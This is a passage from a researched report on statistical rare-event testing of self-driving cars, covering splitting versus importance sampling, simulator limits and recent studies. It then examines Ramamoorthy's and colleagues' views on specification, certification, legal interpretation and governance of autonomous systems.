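The adaptive importance sampler, the researchers' own method from 2022, gave estimates that were about 1,300 times too low for the safe-distance rule and more than 10^18 times too low for unnecessary braking. For the rule about holding up traffic, the sampler produced more failures as it learned, but its estimate of their probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy infer that it was concentrating on a few unlikely failures.

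This casts doubt on the braking result, where a high share of crashes had counted as a sign of success. The braking estimate may still be about right, because the lane change was a harder problem, with more vehicles and more than a single distance for the sampler to learn from. But if the estimate is wrong, the lane-change results suggest that it is more likely to be too low than too high, which would make the system look safer than it is.

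Splitting's estimates were close to the reference values for the first three rules. For the rarest rule, its estimate was about seven times too high, and the variation between repetitions was several times larger than the estimate. That reference value is also rough, because it corresponds to only about five failures per 100,000 runs. The method was also sensitive to how many runs it discarded in each round. For the rarest rule, discarding too few or too many often left a set of runs with identical scores, which stopped the procedure.

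The comparison with plain simulation somewhat overstates the advantage of splitting. At 90% per round, reaching a probability of 2 in 1,000 takes about 60 rounds, which adds about 1,500 partial reruns to the original 250 runs. The same number of complete plain runs would have produced three or four failures, enough for a crude estimate. The reruns are shorter than complete runs, so the two methods don't use the same amount of computation, and Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the comparison is complicated. Splitting should have a clear advantage for much rarer events, but nobody has a reference value for those.

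The method also needs a simulator that can resume from the middle of a run. In 2022 the researchers noted that testers can't jump to arbitrary states in a black-box simulator like CARLA, and ran the lane-change test in a simpler one, CommonRoad.

### Hazards that nobody put in the simulator

Splitting doesn't correct a poor error model, and neither method can account for a hazard that the simulation leaves out. In the lane-change test, only the detector's errors were random. The other vehicles started in the same places every time and didn't react to the car under test. The simulation also had no ice on the road, so more runs could not have shown how often ice would cause a crash.

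Innes and colleagues' 2023 accident-anticipation method, which found the case of the skidding car with unlocked doors, is a way to look for such omissions. It builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a standard procedure in which engineers list the ways a control system could cause harm. That procedure gives little help in finding the circumstances that would lead to the harm. The proof for the door lock pointed to three ways the design could fail: a skid, a faulty signal from the wheels and a faulty signal to the locks. To produce the skid in CARLA, the team considered eight physical quantities, including tyre friction and engine speed, and cut the road's grip by at least half while the car was moving.

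This method doesn't give the probability of the hazards it finds, and the researchers leave it to an engineer to judge whether they are realistic. But a tester who knew how often roads suddenly become slippery could improve a probability estimate by adding that frequency to the simulation and using splitting to estimate the combined risk. Innes and colleagues didn't do this, and the data on road surfaces might be harder to get than the simulations.

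### Where the methods stand in 2026

Staff at one company told Song and colleagues that its testing already included methods similar to subset simulation, a close relative of splitting. Their main reservation was that even simple traffic scenes have a great many variables. When five of them rated twelve open problems, the credibility of simulators came third, with 4.2 out of 5. These concerns come from only one company, but they match the weaknesses of the Edinburgh experiments.

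Innes and Ramamoorthy pointed out that neither splitting nor importance sampling guarantees a limit on the error for a fixed number of runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator that does. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling. In numerical examples, none of which were vehicle tests, the combination was accurate for probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) found that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on where the cut-offs are, so choosing the steps remains a difficulty for the method in general.

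The most realistic recent test comes from Stanford University and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck's planning software by adding errors to its estimate of where a merging car was. In 2,000 plain runs, the truck never hit the car. A simple driver model of the kind common in academic research crashed in 40% of its runs. This is a reason for caution about results from simple controllers, such as the one in the Edinburgh braking test.

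Warner and colleagues then used two search methods. One trained an adversary to cause likely collisions and succeeded in 94.6% of 300 runs, though its collisions tended to follow the same pattern. The other produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and much more probable. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked in time, so the researchers blamed the planner only for the other five. These rates don't measure the truck's chance of crashing, which the researchers don't estimate.

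Their treatment of sensor errors may interest regulators more. Warner and colleagues set an upper limit on the errors an acceptable sensor may make, rather than copying a particular sensor, and they expect any sensor within the limit to be at least as safe as their simulations. An inspector could check a sensor against this limit more easily than they could judge a learned error model. But limiting the size of each error doesn't limit how long it lasts, so the method doesn't solve the problem of consecutive misses.

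Regulators have so far asked for a broader kind of evidence. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and their virtual testing tools must meet credibility criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relied on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and didn't set a single performance figure. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group gave a similar account in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The co-chair added that the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management and monitoring after launch.

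None of these accounts mentions rare-event estimation, and no regulator appears to require it. A manufacturer could still include such an estimate in its safety case, and the assessor would then have to judge whether the simulator and error model behind it are credible. The guidance on simulator credibility was still in draft after the forum received the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a revised version was due for a September 2026 meeting.

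## What does Ramamoorthy think governance needs besides testing?

Before anyone can estimate the chance of a crash, someone has to decide what the car must not do. In solo public statements, Ramamoorthy has said little about who should decide this or how. Ramamoorthy's fullest account is a paper co-written with fourteen others from across the TAS programme. They argue that governance has to cover the people and organisations around a system as well as its software.

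### Ramamoorthy's own statements

In the 2020 announcement, the University of Edinburgh quoted Ramamoorthy as saying that the programme was motivated by autonomous systems becoming more common in society. This explains why governance matters, but not what it should consist of. The university also argued for involving law and ethics, but it made that argument in its own words and did not attribute it to Ramamoorthy.

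In an undated Robohub profile, Ramamoorthy argues that inclusive growth and well-being for all depend on "broad social participation in the scientific enterprise". The posts listed in the profile suggest that Ramamoorthy wrote it between November 2020 and 2024. Ramamoorthy doesn't connect taking part in science with having a say in how regulators treat a driverless bus, which is a different kind of participation.

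Ramamoorthy also gave at least two interviews about trust. One is a short video on whether AI will ever be trustworthy, made by XpoNorth, which supports creative businesses in the Scottish Highlands. The video's description introduces Ramamoorthy as a vice president of Five and links to a research paper from September 2019, which suggests it was made between then and the end of 2020. The other is *Would you Trust a Driverless Car?*, an episode of the Living With AI Podcast, which the TAS hub set up. A notice on the University of Edinburgh's *Ram Ramamoorthy* page mentions Ramamoorthy's "past experience" with Five, so this interview probably dates from 2021 or later. The published descriptions give the questions but not Ramamoorthy's answers.

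Ramamoorthy's latest statement dates from November 2025, at the first meeting of the new Centre for AI in Assistive Autonomy, which Ramamoorthy leads. "We believe autonomy must be human-centred", Ramamoorthy said, according to the centre's *Human-Centred Autonomy Takes Centre Stage at Inaugural Gathering* (2025). Ramamoorthy meant that machines should predict what a particular person can do, adapt to that person and reason together with them. This is a goal for designers, but a regulator could make it a requirement, for example that a driving aid must adjust to an older driver's abilities. The regulator would then have to work out how to check it.

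### When the rule is the problem

The joint paper, *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), is about that kind of difficulty and sets out ten challenges that emerged from a TAS workshop in September 2021. *Communications of the ACM* later published the article, as the University of Edinburgh announced in January 2024 (*Ram Ramamoorthy and colleagues explore specifying for trustworthiness*).

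The sixth challenge concerns governance. Speakers from the programme's research areas identified the first six challenges. Ramamoorthy is the most likely source of this one because he led the governance node and is the only Edinburgh author, but the paper doesn't name the speakers, so the argument is best credited to all fifteen authors.

Engineers usually write a specification by turning a requirement into a precise rule, relying on facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. Elsewhere, the paper gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that tries to build a controller from this rule alone reports that the task is impossible, because the rule allows a wall to move and hit the robot. The engineer has to add that walls stay still. People assume this without noticing, but the missing facts are much harder to list for a street or a hospital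 ward.

The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, tells drivers not to "pull out into traffic so as to cause another driver to slow down". Suppose a self-driving car pulls out 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 metres a second (about 31 mph) and takes five seconds to reach the same speed. It covers 35 metres while the other car covers 70, so the gap shrinks to 25 metres. A driver who is comfortable with that gap carries on, but one who prefers to stay two seconds behind, or 28 metres, brakes. The self-driving car did the same thing in both cases but broke the rule only in the second. If the other car had been speeding at 20 metres a second, its driver would have had to brake to avoid a collision.

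An engineer can make the rule checkable by assuming something about the other driver, such as a maximum speed or a preferred gap. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that if the assumption is wrong, the safety of the whole system is in question. Simulation doesn't solve this problem. In the node's lane-change test, the other vehicles never reacted to the car, so the test could not have shown whether the car made other drivers slow down.

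Medical AI raises the problem of intent. Sometimes the only requirement is that the software agree with an expert, such as a radiologist reading a scan. The paper cites research on software that detected COVID-19 in X-rays by using irrelevant features of the images instead of signs of the disease.

A test can miss this. Suppose, for example, that all the infected patients in the data came from a hospital whose scanner prints a small letter in the corner of each image, and all the healthy ones came from a hospital whose scanner doesn't. Software that checks only for the letter will classify every test image from those two hospitals correctly. At a third hospital, the scanner also prints the letter, and one in ten patients is infected. The software will label every patient there as infected and be wrong about nine in ten of them.

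Abeywickrama and colleagues want specifications for medical AI to require that results don't change with the instrument or its operator, and that the software covers the full range of conditions and severity. Those requirements would probably expose a reliance on the printed letter, but they would help less with a shortcut nobody has thought of. That is one reason the researchers also want explanations of what the software relies on.

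With fairness, each definition can be clear and checkable but conflict with the others. Take a screening tool that finds 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, in each of two groups of 1,000 people:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 67% | 47% |

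The tool has the same error rates for both groups, but a flagged person in the second group is more likely to be healthy, and may have an unnecessary biopsy. Adjusting the tool so that flagged people in both groups are equally likely to be ill would make the error rates unequal, unless the tool stopped flagging any healthy people. Tests can measure both kinds of fairness, but someone has to choose between them and be accountable for the choice.

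### Shared scenarios and outside auditors

Abeywickrama and colleagues conclude that future systems will need both formal and informal governance. For self-driving vehicles, they suggest scenario libraries defined by the community, more use of simulation, and audits by independent third parties. They take this "ecosystem approach" from a paper that Five published a year before the node began. Ramamoorthy and Kerstin Eder, a computer scientist at Bristol, co-wrote both papers.

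The earlier paper is much more specific. Koopman, Hierons and colleagues (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, proposed that the certification process should work like this:

1. A developer that discovers a dangerous situation sends it to a UK certification authority as a test scenario.
2. The authority decides whether to add the scenario to its catalogue for the places and conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive.
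3. An independent test house runs each new system in simulation against the whole catalogue, including scenarios that developers have kept private.
4. A developer whose system fails a private scenario gets only a general description, such as that it failed with a cyclist.

The last step is meant to stop developers from tuning a car to one known test. Companies would have a reason to contribute scenarios, because each accepted one makes the test harder for their competitors. The authority would also audit how the developer manages quality and changes its software, since an update that fixes one fault can introduce another.

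One advantage Koopman and colleagues list is that private test houses would not face the same Freedom of Information requests as a government body. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for journalists or bereaved families to find out how a car had performed. Five had a commercial interest in secrecy. The proposal does include a public description of how the test house decides whether a system has passed.

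The two papers differ on how far driving rules can be turned into code. In 2019, Koopman and colleagues called for a complete, machine-readable "Digital Highway Code", with exceptions for cases such as crossing the centre line to get round an obstruction. They acknowledged the difficulty, noting that one formal model of blameless driving would limit a car to 10–15 mph near a child playing by parked cars, where in their view people drive safely at 20–25 mph. In 2022, Abeywickrama and colleagues treated the lack of machine-readable rules as an open research problem and stressed how much existing practice depends on human interpretation.

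The later paper also calls for new tools, including causal explanations that cover more than one decision. A regulator needs to know which information the screening software depends on across many patients, because that would reveal its use of the printed letter. An explanation of why the software flagged one patient might look convincing without revealing this. Knowing this would also help testers find unusual cases and set limits on where the system may operate.

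### Do most failures start with people?

The sixth challenge calls for more than technical tools. It argues that people's trust also depends on who is responsible for a system, including the team that designed and deployed it and the organisation behind them. It calls these human arrangements the "outer loop" and attributes the "vast majority of system failures" to mistakes made there.

They give no figures, examples or references for this claim. It is also hard to test, because the cause an investigator identifies depends on how far back the investigator looks. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, the investigator could blame the neural network, the engineers who collected too few images of dark clothing, or the manager who approved the launch. Almost every fault in a designed system can be traced to somebody's decision, so the claim is nearly true by definition.

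A more useful claim would be that better management would have prevented most failures. Checking it would take a large collection of investigated cases. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the UKRI-funded programme Responsible AI UK and a European partner, says that the field has no robust process for recording failures and learning from them, and that the details don't always become public.

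Some evidence supports the weaker claim that the setting matters a great deal. *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) cites a study of software for detecting diabetic eye disease. Once clinics started using the software, its performance depended on their workflow, infrastructure and culture, which a test on stored images would not have shown.

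Abeywickrama and colleagues mainly recommend that regulation begin with a comprehensive map of responsibilities, so that engineers can design tools to fit it. This makes sense even without the claim about most failures. For the screening tool, the map might show who chose the training images, who decides when to flag a patient, who approves updates and who can switch the software off. Ethnographers would then study the system in use to find the real obstacles to trustworthiness, which might include, for instance, that the person with authority to switch it off is never on the ward.

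The node didn't follow this order, since Ramamoorthy's group was publishing testing methods before the 2021 workshop. A research project can reasonably work on responsibilities and tests at the same time, but a regulator who took the advice would have to settle responsibilities first.

### What the legal researchers found

Urquhart, one of the node's two legal leads, wrote *Legal Provocations* with two computer scientists at Nottingham, with some funding from the node's grant. They closely read the EU's 2021 draft AI Act and asked what it would mean for people who design how humans and computers interact. They collected no data, and their findings are interpretations of a draft that changed before it became law.

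Much of what they found fits the engineering approach. The draft treated trustworthiness as managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems would have to check their data, keep automatic logs, write detailed technical documentation and test for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as normal use. The draft also included something like a map of responsibilities, with separate duties for providers, importers, distributors and users. A distributor that put its own name on a system or changed its purpose would take on the provider's duties.

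Urquhart and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations than many engineers. They argue that the draft required systems to be understandable so that a person could act to prevent harm. "Action not explanation is imperative", they write. The person overseeing a high-risk system had to be able to recognise over-reliance on it, override its output and stop it. On this reading, a clear account of why the software flagged a patient isn't enough if the nurse who reads it can't overrule the result. In the sixth challenge, explanations are mainly meant to help developers and regulators find faults. The two positions are compatible, but a tool built for finding faults may be of little use to someone who has to intervene, and vice versa.

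The testing methods need a legal rule with a fixed meaning, because a robustness score can't be calculated without one. But Urquhart and colleagues describe the law as "a lively interpretive framework" in which people dispute how rules apply. In their example, many technical researchers took the EU's data protection law to include a right to an explanation of automated decisions and developed methods for providing explanations, while lawyers went on debating whether the right existed. An engineer who turns a traffic law into logic could likewise choose a reading that a court later rejects, and the tests would then measure compliance with the wrong rule.

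Urquhart and colleagues also question whether compliance makes a system trustworthy. They argue that a company could meet all the draft's design requirements and still violate fundamental rights, because the requirements mostly describe good engineering practice and give designers no guidance on protecting those rights. The draft gave citizens no rights either, although other laws did. Their objection applies to any assurance that ends when the system meets its specification, including the node's tests.

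Some of the node's researchers tried to combine the two approaches. According to the University of Edinburgh, Burkhard Schafer, the other legal lead, studied how systems could embody legal norms and human values. Schafer and Urquhart worked with Andrew Ireland, the formal-methods researcher at Heriot-Watt, on two 2022 papers about legal reasoning in the design of AI vehicles. One presented a legal support system for designers. The other dealt with inconsistent or uncertain reasoning, which is a more promising starting point than assuming that every rule has one clear meaning.

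Design Informatics at the University of Edinburgh lists both papers among five of the node's outputs. The others are *Legal Provocations*, a paper on risk in AI and a 2024 paper on social measures of trust in medical AI. Ramamoorthy didn't co-write any of the five, while Urquhart co-wrote them all, so they are better evidence of the views of the node's legal and social researchers than of Ramamoorthy's.

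### What reached policy?

The 2025 white paper by RAi UK draws on lessons from the whole TAS programme, but it doesn't mention the node, Ramamoorthy or *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*. Ramamoorthy did not co-author the white paper or take part in the April 2025 workshop behind it.

Some of the same ideas appear in the white paper. The writers warn that a lack of systematic specifications makes systems harder to verify, and they ask how to avoid gaps in accountability when several parties contribute to an outcome. Amel Bennaceur, who co-wrote *On Specifying*, took part in the workshop, as did John McDermid, a co-author of the 2019 certification paper. Either could have contributed these ideas, but they were also common in the field by then. A white paper by researchers is also only advice to policymakers.

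UK law on self-driving vehicles was under review before the node existed. In November 2018, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published their first consultation paper, which covered safety assurance and civil and criminal liability. It received 178 responses. The node therefore can't have put these subjects on the agenda, though it could have influenced later stages. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Evidence that the node shaped the Act would have to come from a consultation response or drafting document that drew on the node's work.

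Ramamoorthy has a clearer connection to government through Five, where he was scientific adviser until 2023. The Department for Transport commissioned the *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, which wrote it with Five, the University of York and TRL. The framework recommended against a prescriptive approval process for low-speed automated vehicles, partly because the technology was changing quickly. It carries a disclaimer that its contents don't necessarily represent the department's position. Ramamoorthy's role at Five doesn't establish that he personally contributed to the framework.
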